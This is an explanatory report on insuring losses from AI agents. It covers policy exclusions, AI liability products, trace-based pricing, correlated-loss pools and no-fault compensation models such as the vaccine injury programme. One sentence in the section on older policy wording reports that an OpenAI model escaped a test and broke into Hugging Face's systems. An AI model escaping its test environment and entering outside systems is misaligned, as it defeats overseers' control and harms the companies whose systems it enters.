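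In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). That exclusion defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*), so the term clearly includes agents built on language models.

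These exclusions matter less for lost money than the publicity suggests, because general liability insurance never covered most pure economic loss. The supplier in Case 2 suffered no injury or property damage, so the firm's general liability policy would not have paid even without the exclusion. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers clients' financial losses from a company's mistakes, is much more relevant.

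The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed an exclusion that applies to errors and omissions policies and to directors and officers policies. It bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to CSIS, so a business could lose its cover merely because someone suing it alleged that AI was involved. Leung and colleagues found that, on a cautious reading, a Berkley exclusion removes cover for 39 of the 55 AI threats they studied, compared with three for ISO's forms.

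More than 60 insurers asked to use AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. An approved exclusion isn't necessarily in use, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. In *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said the rise in filings was probably a prelude to adoption. In July, ISO confirmed it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

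*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI that September. The next month, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports. That seems right, because so much software now contains AI that excluding anything "incorporating" it could remove cover for ordinary mistakes.

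Older policy wording can also defeat a claim. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review with input from about 700 security chiefs then advised companies to check how their cyber and errors-and-omissions policies define a "user". A policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover an agent's actions.

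### Policies that cover agents' mistakes

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 through a product called aiSure. A developer guarantees its clients a level of performance, and the policy pays if the model falls short. Before issuing a policy, the insurer examines how the developer built, updates and monitors the model, then uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A version sold with the insurer Mosaic since February 2026 covers up to 15 million euros or US dollars, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026).

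Claims can be quick under this design because nobody has to prove carelessness. However, a target for average accuracy doesn't suit rare, expensive mistakes. An agent that gets one of 10,000 payments wrong is 99.99% accurate, even if that mistake costs a supplier $180,000. Munich Re describes the product as suited to frequent, small losses. Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment are left to the customer's other policies, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

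Armilla's policy fits Case 2 better. Underwriters at Lloyd's back it, and it pays legal costs and liabilities when an AI product fails to work as intended, for example by making critical errors or inventing facts, according to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*. It covers up to $25 million.

AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover and ties it to a certificate. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents that businesses use for customer support, was the first company to obtain such a policy. To get the certificate, its agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

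AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing bonds paid for the ratings. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own business. Their reply is only partly reassuring, because AIUC is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers cover the claims.

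Some policies exclude most businesses that use agents, because those businesses rely on someone else's model. According to CSIS, the insurer AXA XL's AI policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not users of outside services such as ChatGPT.

Leung and colleagues compared their 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a public position, they claimed to cover the threat in 53% of cases, excluded it in 20% and left it unclear in 28%. The researchers used marketing material rather than contracts, so insurers would probably pay in fewer cases. Coverage also didn't match past incidents. A companion study of 3,054 incidents found no recorded losses from model drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change, yet seven products covered it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

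These products are for businesses, so they offer little directly to the user in Case 1, who got an unwanted $900 item. A developer could promise its users refunds and insure that promise, much as Munich Re's customers insure their guarantees. That would also be cheaper to run than millions of tiny policies.

Developers with few assets have less reason to buy cover. If the faulty update in Case 3 has a 2% chance of happening each year, insuring the whole $40 million loss would cost at least $800,000 a year. An uninsured developer with $10 million expects to lose only $200,000 a year, so it saves money by not buying cover. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends making insurance compulsory for some uses of AI, as it is for drivers. This would help most with developers like the one in Case 3, if an insurer would sell them a policy.

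### Pricing each task from the agent's log

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes "trace-economic underwriting", which bases the price of insuring each task on the agent's action log, or trace. The usual alternative is to charge everyone who uses the same agent the same premium, even though deleting a record costs nothing in a test system and could cause a large loss in a bank's live accounts.

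The method sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting. It then scores the action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened and how clearly the log ties the agent to the result. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that changes nothing scores zero overall. Reading a file gets 0 for irreversibility, emailing an outsider 0.8, a completed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1.

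The task's overall risk score gives 60% of the weight to the average action and 40% to the riskiest ones, so that one dangerous step stands out among many harmless ones. A formula converts the score into a probability of failure. Fixed rules then estimate the expected claim from the customer's assets and the policy's terms.

In one worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates, then updates a live database. Eight of its ten steps, such as reading files and running tests, score zero. Updating the database without a trial run raises the estimated probability of failure from 6% to about 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, which covers the expected loss plus 5%, a $50 fee, and 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

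Nobody would pay $12,324 to insure a $29,200 task. The calculation is more useful as a warning, because it identifies the dangerous step before the agent takes it. Xu and colleagues estimate that a human review costs a typical software company about $80, so pausing for one is the better choice.

A simulation tested trace-based pricing on 25,000 tasks for four types of customer, from those with about $2,000 at risk to financial firms with $250,000. A single premium for everyone missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while trace-based pricing missed it by $569. Under the single premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

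The simulation can't show that real logs would predict losses this well. Xu and colleagues generated each simulated log from the task's true probability of failure plus some noise, so the logs were bound to contain information about the risk. On 5,000 real coding tasks, their score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the improvement in the simulation also came from distinguishing small customers from financial firms, which a competent insurer would do without logs.

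Xu and colleagues then applied the method to the logs of 1,000 real coding tasks, requesting a review only when it would save more than it cost. The method reviewed 19% of the tasks and cut the average loss in the worst 5% of all tasks by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler rule that stopped every dangerous type of action intervened in 26% of tasks and left that average at about $5,000.

The researchers used real logs, but they matched the tasks to invented customers, calculated the losses by formula and assumed how much of each loss a review would prevent. An expert who checked 300 of the resulting labels accepted 295 unchanged, which makes the rules plausible but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. The comparison between the two ways of choosing reviews is therefore more informative than the 72% figure.

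The method also requires agents with a defined role, because an insurer has to compare each log with similar past ones. It could suit an agent that only handles messages with suppliers, as in Case 2. A personal assistant that shops, trades and writes emails can lose money in too many ways for this comparison to work.

### Why more customers don't dilute a shared failure

Better pricing can't solve the problem of correlated losses. Suppose that a shared failure, such as a faulty model update, has probability q each year. Let μ₀ be the average claim per customer in an ordinary year and μ₁ the average in a year with a shared failure. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

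q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)².

With independent losses, it would approach zero. The formula doesn't include the number of customers, so adding more can't reduce this part of the risk.

For the same agent, if losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average claim is about $4 with 20,000 users and 56 cents with a million. If instead one failure hits everyone, and there are no claims in other years, the formula gives a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 × $4,000², or a standard deviation of $560, for any large number of users. The insurer still collects about $80 from each user, but in the bad year it owes each of them $4,000. If it holds less than $4,000 per user, it goes bankrupt, and the chance of this is 2% a year however many customers it has.

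An insurer can reduce the risk by spreading its customers across different models. If customers are split equally among four models that fail independently, the standard deviation halves to $280. But there are few leading models, and their failures may not be independent. Developers increasingly train on the same benchmark tests, which may make their models behave alike, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. The tests also don't measure whether a failure would affect many customers at once.

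Insurers handle hurricanes, which also cause correlated losses, partly by selling some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Those bonds need a trigger that both sides can measure, such as wind speed. Leung and colleagues point out that a model's failure has no such trigger or scale, and they found no product that covers one developer's failure across many insurers' customers. They expect insurers to cap what they will pay for any one developer's failure, or to exclude it entirely. A cap could keep an insurer solvent, but the victims in Case 3 would bear any losses above it.

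### Layered pools and the nuclear example

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst nuclear accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 committed the government to pay up to $500 million on top of the $60 million that insurers would offer. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry.

Today the operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country, involved or not, owes up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that level. Congress has committed itself to considering what to do about any losses above the cap, but it has set aside no money for them.

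The second layer would suit AI because operators pay into it only after an accident, so nobody has to estimate the probability of one in advance. It also gives each operator a financial interest in the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

CSIS objects that nuclear power involves about a hundred reactors at known sites under a single regulator, whereas companies have built AI into millions of business processes. This is a strong objection to a pool of everyone who uses agents, but a weaker one to a pool of the leading models' developers, who are few and easy to identify. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC study, suggests a mutual insurer owned by those developers to cover catastrophic losses, alongside government backstops.

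Case 3 wouldn't need a backstop. If the developer lost its whole $10 million, thirty others could cover the remaining $30 million by paying $1 million each. But startups that have promised to pay if there is an accident may not have the money when one happens. Nuclear operators have to show every year that they could pay, and AI companies could similarly provide guarantees or post collateral in advance.

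A government backstop would matter for losses on the scale of the $100 billion in direct losses in the AIUC study's worst scenario. Leung and colleagues rate a backstop as the option with the highest moral hazard, because companies have less to fear from a disaster that taxpayers will pay for. They recommend leaving insurers and their customers with a share of every loss. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop now but phase it in.

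### Shipowners' clubs as a model

An 1854 law exposed British shipowners to large claims for injuries and damage to other people's property. Ordinary insurers didn't want to cover these claims, so shipowners began to insure one another, opening their first mutual club in 1855. Twelve protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage (Afroze 2026, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*).

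The clubs belong to their members and make no profit. Shipowners on each board set the strategy, while professional managers assess risks and handle claims. All the clubs share any claim above $10 million, and they jointly buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) up to $3.1 billion. For larger claims, they can call on members for more money, up to a total of about $9 billion.

Every member pays for a careless member's accidents, so the clubs inspect ships and can raise a member's fees or refuse to insure it. Refusal is a serious threat because most major oil ports turn away tankers without this insurance. Western governments used this requirement against Iran in 2012 by cutting off insurance for ships carrying its oil, and its exports fell sharply.

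Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, human resources and healthcare. Developers and deployers would pay in, and membership would be compulsory for firms above a certain size, such as a vendor whose systems handle more than 100,000 credit applications a year. Contributions would rise with the number of people affected and fall for members with regular audits and human oversight. A board elected by the members would set the safety rules and decide which losses the pool covers. It could also suspend a member's cover until the member fixed its problems.

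Victims would claim directly from the pool and would not have to prove fault. The pool's staff would investigate, and the pool could then seek to recover what it paid from members who had been careless or broken its rules. Each pool would pay claims of up to $50 million itself, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest.

Direct claims would be an important change from the shipping model. P&I clubs traditionally reimburse a member only after the member has paid the victim, and in 1990 Britain's House of Lords upheld this rule even when the member was insolvent. Later laws made exceptions, including for oil pollution. A pool that copied the traditional rule would give the supplier in Case 2 nothing, because the bankrupt firm could not pay the supplier first.

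Even if victims could claim directly, the small firm in Case 2 would probably fall below the size threshold and outside Afroze's three sectors. The pool would help the supplier only if it covered every agent that a member developer had sold. Victims would also have no seats on the board that decides which losses qualify, and the members on the board would save money by defining those losses narrowly. An independent body should decide which losses qualify, or at least hear appeals.

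Members of an AI pool would also find it harder to police one another. A shipping club's inspector can look at a ship's hull, but AI companies would have to show test results and logs to a pool run partly by their competitors. Afroze recognises that such cooperation would need protection from antitrust law.

Correlated losses are the biggest problem with the analogy. Ships seldom sink at the same time, so the other members can afford to pay when one is lost. If most members of an AI pool relied on the same model, they would all make claims together and have to cover one another's losses while suffering their own. Mutuals that sell cover to crypto users face a similar difficulty when many of those users depend on the same program. Organising pools by sector makes this worse, because competitors often buy the same software. A pool that mixed sectors and limited its dependence on any one model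 would be safer.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance can weaken a developer's reason to be careful. The $30 safeguard from the previous section cuts a developer's expected losses from $80 to $20 per user, but a fully insured developer that pays the same premium either way has no reason to install it. An insurer that can check for the safeguard could take $45 per user off the premium of a developer that installs it. Both companies would gain, because the insurer expects to save $60 per user. Premiums that vary with the customer's own risk are called risk-rated.

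Insurers have helped make some industries safer. In 1896, fire insurers founded the US association that writes fire safety codes, and car insurers pay for crash tests that have influenced vehicle design for decades. But a building's materials are easy to inspect, and insurers had long records of which ones burned.

Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. In a 2025 study described by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little of policyholders and enforced those requirements inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks.

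After ransomware claims surged around 2020, many insurers did begin to insist on basic protections such as two-step login, though seemingly only after losing money. CSIS blames the earlier failure on insurers being unable to see inside their customers' systems and not pooling data on incidents. It proposes a federal database of AI incidents, and Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reporting. Such data would also help to fill the gap in claims history.

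Insurers of AI agents can't simply reuse their cyber checklists. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, told Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. But insurers can see more of what an agent does from its log, however imperfect, than they could ever see of a company's general security. The startup Harbor plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer has much more influence if it can stop a payment than if it only reads a questionnaire once a year.

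CSIS fears that insurers are regulating by withdrawing coverage, since many businesses won't do what they can't insure. Exclusions apply to careful and careless companies alike, and they restore the incentive to be careful only for companies rich enough to bear their own losses.

A certificate or inspection also applies only to the agent as it was when tested, and the loss in Case 3 came from a later update. An insurer could require developers to release each update to 1% of users first. In Case 3, this would have limited the loss to $400,000 across 200 users, instead of $40 million across 20,000, provided the fault appeared before the wider release. This precaution costs little, and the insurer could check compliance in the developer's release records.

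## How well do no-fault compensation schemes work?

The best-known American no-fault fund, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, has paid more than three-quarters of the claims it decided in the past decade, but it takes two to three years per claim and spends a growing share of its money on lawyers. A separate federal programme for COVID-19 vaccines has approved fewer than 2% of the claims it has decided. Neither requires proof of fault, so the gap between their approval rates comes largely from how Congress designed them.

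The evidence on whether no-fault schemes make people careless is less clear. It comes mostly from car accidents and workplace injuries, and it suggests that the effect depends largely on whether careless people end up paying more.

### Why Congress protected vaccine makers

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, sensational television programmes about vaccine injuries in children set off a wave of lawsuits. Most concerned DTP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to the Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), DTP makers faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

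The same pattern later affected medical implants. For vaccines, Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), people injured by a covered vaccine generally can't sue its maker, or whoever gave it, for more than $1,000 until they have gone through the compensation programme.

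A tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents pays for the awards. A dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is therefore taxed $2.25. Manufacturers pay the tax but can pass it on in the price, so vaccinated people or their insurers probably bear most of it.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a woman gets a flu shot and her shoulder starts to hurt that night. A year later she still can't lift her arm above her head. Injections given too high on the arm can cause this injury.

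Someone who believes a vaccine injured them has three years from the first symptom to file a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. The petition is against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer or the nurse. The petitioner must show that the vaccination caused the injury and that its effects lasted more than six months or led to surgery in hospital, but doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless.

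The programme's most useful feature is the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists 16 types of vaccine and 14 injuries, with a period in which each injury must begin. If a claim matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves otherwise. For shoulder injuries the period is 48 hours, so this woman qualifies. If her pain had started two weeks later, she would have had to offer a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing, which usually means hiring an expert.

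Staff at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the agency that runs the programme, read her medical records, and the Justice Department then files the government's position. A special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, decides whether she qualifies and how much she should get. She can recover medical costs and lost earnings without limit, but no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering. If she had died, her estate would have received a fixed $250,000. Congress set both amounts in 1986 and has never raised them. Inflation has since cut their value by about two-thirds.

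The fund pays her lawyer separately, at hourly rates from a published schedule. It usually pays even if she loses, provided she filed in good faith and had a reasonable basis for the claim. The lawyer may not take a share of her award.

She can then accept the award and give up the right to sue, or reject it and go to court. Few people would gain by rejecting an award, because the Act limits what they can win in court. It generally rules out damages for unavoidable side effects, and in *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court interpreted this as barring every claim that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Claims over a badly made batch or a missing warning can still succeed.

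The two sides usually settle. Of the 11,050 successful claims filed between 2006 and 2024, the government conceded 4,010 and settled 6,506 without accepting that the vaccine caused the injury, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The other 534, or 5%, ended in a contested decision. The table is probably a large part of the reason, since it helps both sides predict how a special master would rule.

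### Does the programme pay, and at what cost?

Between 1988 and August 1, 2026, people filed 30,096 petitions. The programme decided 26,670 of them, paying 13,310 and dismissing 13,360. Victims received $5.02 billion.

The even split is an average, and the success rate has risen sharply. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research group, finds that 28% of claims decided between fiscal years 2006 and 2015 succeeded, compared with 77% in the following decade. The first figure includes more than 4,000 dismissals in 2011 and 2012, mostly of claims that vaccines had caused autism, after special masters heard several theories together and found no causal link. The second figure reflects the addition of shoulder injuries to the table in 2017. The rate may still be rising. The programme compensated 1,452 of the 1,713 petitions it decided between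 June 2024 and November 2025, or 85%, according to Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025), which was presented to the commission that advises on the programme.

Decisions have taken much longer than Congress intended. It first set a target of 365 days, then shortened it to 240 days in 1989. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office found that claims filed since 1999 had taken an average of five and a half years, or three and a half without the autism claims. Claims now usually take two to three years, little better than the median of around three years for a federal lawsuit to reach trial, although claimants have much less to prove. The law still allows only eight special masters to decide claims, and they received 1,301 new petitions in fiscal year 2025, 62% more than ten years earlier.

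The delay also gives lawyers a way around the programme. A claimant whose petition is still undecided after 240 days can withdraw it and sue. One lawyer filed and then withdrew about 320 petitions over Gardasil, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer, so that the clients could sue its maker, Merck. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes one of these cases, in which a special master refused to pay the lawyer's fees. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that people who had filed their petitions too late could not join the lawsuit against Merck.

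The programme's legal costs are more worrying for anyone who wants to copy it for small losses. Over its lifetime, lawyers have received $650 million, or 11% of everything the fund has paid to claimants and lawyers. But in fiscal year 2025 their share was 31%. HRSA's figures show why:

| Fiscal year | Awards paid | Average award | Lawyers' fees and costs per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 251 | $862,000 | $38,000 |
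| 2025 | 1,037 | $138,000 | $44,000 |

The average award fell by 84% as milder injuries such as damaged shoulders became common, but the legal work for each successful claim cost about as much as before. (The last column excludes interim payments and fees for failed claims.) A hearing with medical records, lawyers and a judge costs roughly the same whatever the size of the claim. That cost is reasonable for an injury worth $862,000, but not for an unwanted $900 purchase.

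Administration is expensive. According to KFF, the fund spent $314 million in fiscal year 2025, of which victims received $143 million. Some of the rest may have come back, since the fund's income that year included $63 million in refunds. On these figures, roughly half of the money spent reached victims, close to the 53 cents in the dollar that the US Chamber of Commerce estimates for ordinary lawsuits. Victims don't have to prove fault, but arguing about causation still costs money.

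The fund could afford more special masters and higher caps. It held $4.70 billion at the end of November 2025, according to Rizek (2025), in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*. In fiscal year 2025 it earned $169 million in interest, more than it paid to victims, and collected another $131 million in tax. Congress would have to pass a law to make these changes, and the bills to do so have stalled.

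### Who controls the list of injuries

The health secretary can change the table by regulation, after consulting the advisory commission and allowing 180 days for public comment. This makes the programme adaptable but exposes it to politics. Shoulder injuries went onto the table in 2017. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the health department issued a rule to remove them but later withdrew it.

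Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the current US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, called the federal vaccine injury compensation programme a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption" in 2025 and promised to overhaul it. He argues that it should cover more conditions, including autism, which no credible evidence links to vaccines. Some of his allies want to add as many as 300 conditions.

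KFF notes a concern that adding a condition as common as autism could bankrupt the fund, and a rough calculation supports it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that about one in 31 American eight-year-olds has autism, which at 3.6 million births a year would mean some 116,000 new claimants annually. Even at the 2025 average award of $138,000, they would be owed $16 billion a year, but the fund holds less than $5 billion and collects $131 million in tax. Not every family would claim, and a court might strike down the change. Still, a no-fault fund stays solvent only if someone keeps its list of covered harms tied to evidence.

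Other changes in 2025 and 2026 have affected the programme indirectly. A vaccine can join it only if the CDC recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the childhood schedule, and officials then issued a new one, which a federal court put on hold on March 16, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026). If the new schedule took effect, the programme's coverage of vaccines no longer recommended could come into question. In October the health department announced a research clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to Alvarado's *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (2026). More reports could lead to more claims.

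### The emergency programme that pays almost nobody

People who believe a COVID-19 vaccine injured them must use a different scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 2005, fearing that companies would refuse to make vaccines and drugs for a pandemic or a bioterrorist attack without protection from lawsuits. It pays death benefits, lost income and medical costs that nobody else has covered, but nothing for pain and suffering.

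The table compares the two schemes. The vaccine figures are from HRSA and run to August 1, 2026. The countermeasures figures are from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) and run to June 1, except for total payments, which are from KFF's analysis in May.

| | Vaccine programme | Countermeasures programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeals to the courts | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court |
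| Time to file | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the vaccine or drug |
| Injuries presumed to be covered | 14 | None for COVID-19 vaccines |
| Lawyers | The fund usually pays | The claimant pays |
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Yearly decisions by Congress |
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Claims approved | 13,310 (50%) | 149 (1.9%) |
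| Paid to claimants | $5.02 billion | Just over $13 million |

The countermeasures programme had approved the claims of 149 people, and 90 of them had received money. Three payments of $5.9 million, $2.3 million and $1.8 million made up about three-quarters of the total paid, and most of the others were for less than $10,000.

Not all of the gap should be attributed to unfairness. Claimants filed about 16 petitions per million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 2.6 per million doses of the vaccines in the older programme. COVID-19 vaccines became a bitter political issue, so a larger share of the claims about them may be mistaken, and even a generous programme would have rejected many of those claims.

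However, the reasons for the denials suggest that a scheme's design matters a great deal. Of 7,855 denied claims, 2,673 missed the one-year deadline and 3,081 lacked the required medical records, together 73% of denials. Only 1,682 (21%) failed because the claimant couldn't prove a covered injury. In the older programme, the fund pays for a lawyer, who would usually gather the records and track the deadline. The countermeasures programme saved money on lawyers, and many of its claimants never got a decision on whether the vaccine had hurt them.

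Its standard of proof is also harder to meet. Claimants need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" of a direct link, which is hard to find for a new vaccine. In July 2026 the health department planned to propose a table of presumed COVID-19 injuries in November and take comments until January 2027, according to *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* (CIDRAP, University of Minnesota). A table would help people whose injuries match it, but would not by itself help those who lack records or apply too late.

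### Do drivers take less care under no-fault insurance?

Massachusetts introduced no-fault motor insurance in 1971, and more than a dozen states followed within a few years. Under these laws a driver's own insurer pays for medical care and lost wages up to a limit, whoever caused the crash. An injured person can sue the other driver only if the injury is serious enough. States define that threshold by the type of injury or the size of the medical bills. Careless drivers therefore face fewer lawsuits, which may lead them to drive even less carefully.

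In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia tested whether no-fault laws lead to more traffic deaths. Using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, they compared changes in deaths in states that adopted no-fault laws with changes elsewhere. They estimated that the laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%. They also found that deaths rose as more drivers became insured, which is ordinary moral hazard.

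David Loughran of the RAND Corporation reached a different answer in *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents in the United States* (2001). He also compared trends in states that adopted no-fault in the 1970s with trends in states that kept ordinary lawsuits. He found that no-fault had no statistically significant effect on fatal accidents, the overall accident rate or signs of careless driving.

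Both studies depend on a small group of states that changed their laws within about five years. An oil crisis and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour came in the same years and affected states differently. With such data, a study could easily miss a true increase of 6% or find a false one. So Loughran's result doesn't prove that the effect is zero, and Cohen and Dehejia's estimate could change with different years or controls. A small increase in deaths seems possible, but a large one doesn't.

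Even that would be weak evidence about a scheme for lost money, since a company, unlike a driver, risks no injury when its agent makes a mistake. Most no-fault states also kept some financial penalties. The at-fault driver normally still owes for damage to the other car, and in Massachusetts a driver who causes a crash pays a higher premium. Removing a company's liability without replacing it with another financial penalty could therefore reduce its care more than no-fault reduced drivers' care.

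The motor schemes also failed to control costs. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Anderson, Heaton and Carroll, 2010) found that the laws had become more expensive than their supporters predicted, mainly because medical costs grew faster in no-fault states. Colorado abandoned no-fault in 2003, and about a dozen states still have it.

### Risk-rated premiums and deaths at work

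Before 1911, an injured American worker usually had to sue the employer and prove negligence, and often lost. States replaced this system one by one with workers' compensation, under which the employer pays medical bills and typically two-thirds of lost wages for any injury at work, regardless of fault. In return, the worker gives up the right to sue the employer and gets nothing for pain and suffering.

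Unlike the vaccine tax, the price an employer pays for workers' compensation insurance depends on its own record. An insurer starts with a rate for the type of work and multiplies it by a factor based on the company's recent claims, usually over three years. A builder with a payroll of $10 million and a rate of $2 per $100 of payroll would have a basic premium of $200,000. A bad record might raise the factor to 1.3 and the premium to $260,000, while a good one might lower them to 0.8 and $160,000. The builder could therefore save up to $100,000 a year by preventing accidents, even though nobody has to find it at fault.

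Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated the effect of workers' compensation on workplace deaths in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989). They combined a national survey of workers with federal records of deaths on the job, and used differences in the benefits that states required employers to pay. Death rates were lower where benefits were higher and an accident therefore cost the employer's insurer more. They calculated that without workers' compensation, deaths at work would rise by more than 20%.

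That figure is an extrapolation, because Moore and Viscusi could observe more and less generous systems but hardly any employers outside the system. States with higher benefits may also have had safer workplaces for other reasons. But evidence on injuries supports their explanation. John Ruser, in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (1985), found that higher benefits went with more injuries overall, partly because workers had more reason to report them or stay at home. The increase was smaller in large workplaces, whose premiums depend more on their own records. A small firm has too few accidents for an insurer to tell bad luck from carelessness, so it pays close to the average rate.

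Price Fishback's *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987) reported that fatal accidents in coal mines rose in the early 20th century after states made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. Miners worked in small groups far from any supervisor, and many were paid by the ton, so they had a reason to hurry. Mine owners seem to have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to watch the miners. A risk-rated premium can change behaviour only if the company paying it has an affordable way to prevent the losses.

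### What the vaccine tax does to safety and research

The vaccine tax gives manufacturers almost no reason to make their products safer. Two companies that sell the same type of vaccine pay the same $0.75, even if one of them causes ten times as many injuries. Until 1997 Congress taxed some vaccines more than others, charging $4.56 on a dose of DTP, which had produced the most claims, and only $0.29 on polio vaccine. But every DTP maker still paid the same rate, however careful it was.

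Shoulder injuries show the mismatch most clearly. They usually result from the way someone gave the injection, yet the manufacturer's tax pays for them and the law protects the clinic from being sued. The person who could prevent the injury at almost no cost bears none of the loss. Once the fund has paid a victim, the Act lets it take over the victim's legal claims, but this right is worth little because the Act has already blocked most of those claims.

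HRSA's figures work out to about two successful claims per million vaccine doses. Vaccines remain safe mainly because the Food and Drug Administration licenses them, inspects factories and can stop sales. A no-fault fund is reasonable as long as a regulator with real powers enforces safety in place of liability.

There is better evidence that the programme encouraged research. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), the MIT economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable: the 1986 Act's protection from lawsuits, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu shots. She compared the diseases these policies affected with similar diseases they didn't. The number of new clinical trials for vaccines against the affected diseases rose about 2.5 times.

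This estimate covers all three policies together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the liability shield. The other two increased sales directly, which may matter more to companies. More trials also don't prove that the vaccines were better. Her result does fit the implant case, where protecting suppliers from lawsuits brought new products back after several years. Together, these studies make it likely that a fund combined with immunity can keep companies in a market they would otherwise leave. They don't show that the immunity is harmless without a strong regulator.

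### What made the schemes workable

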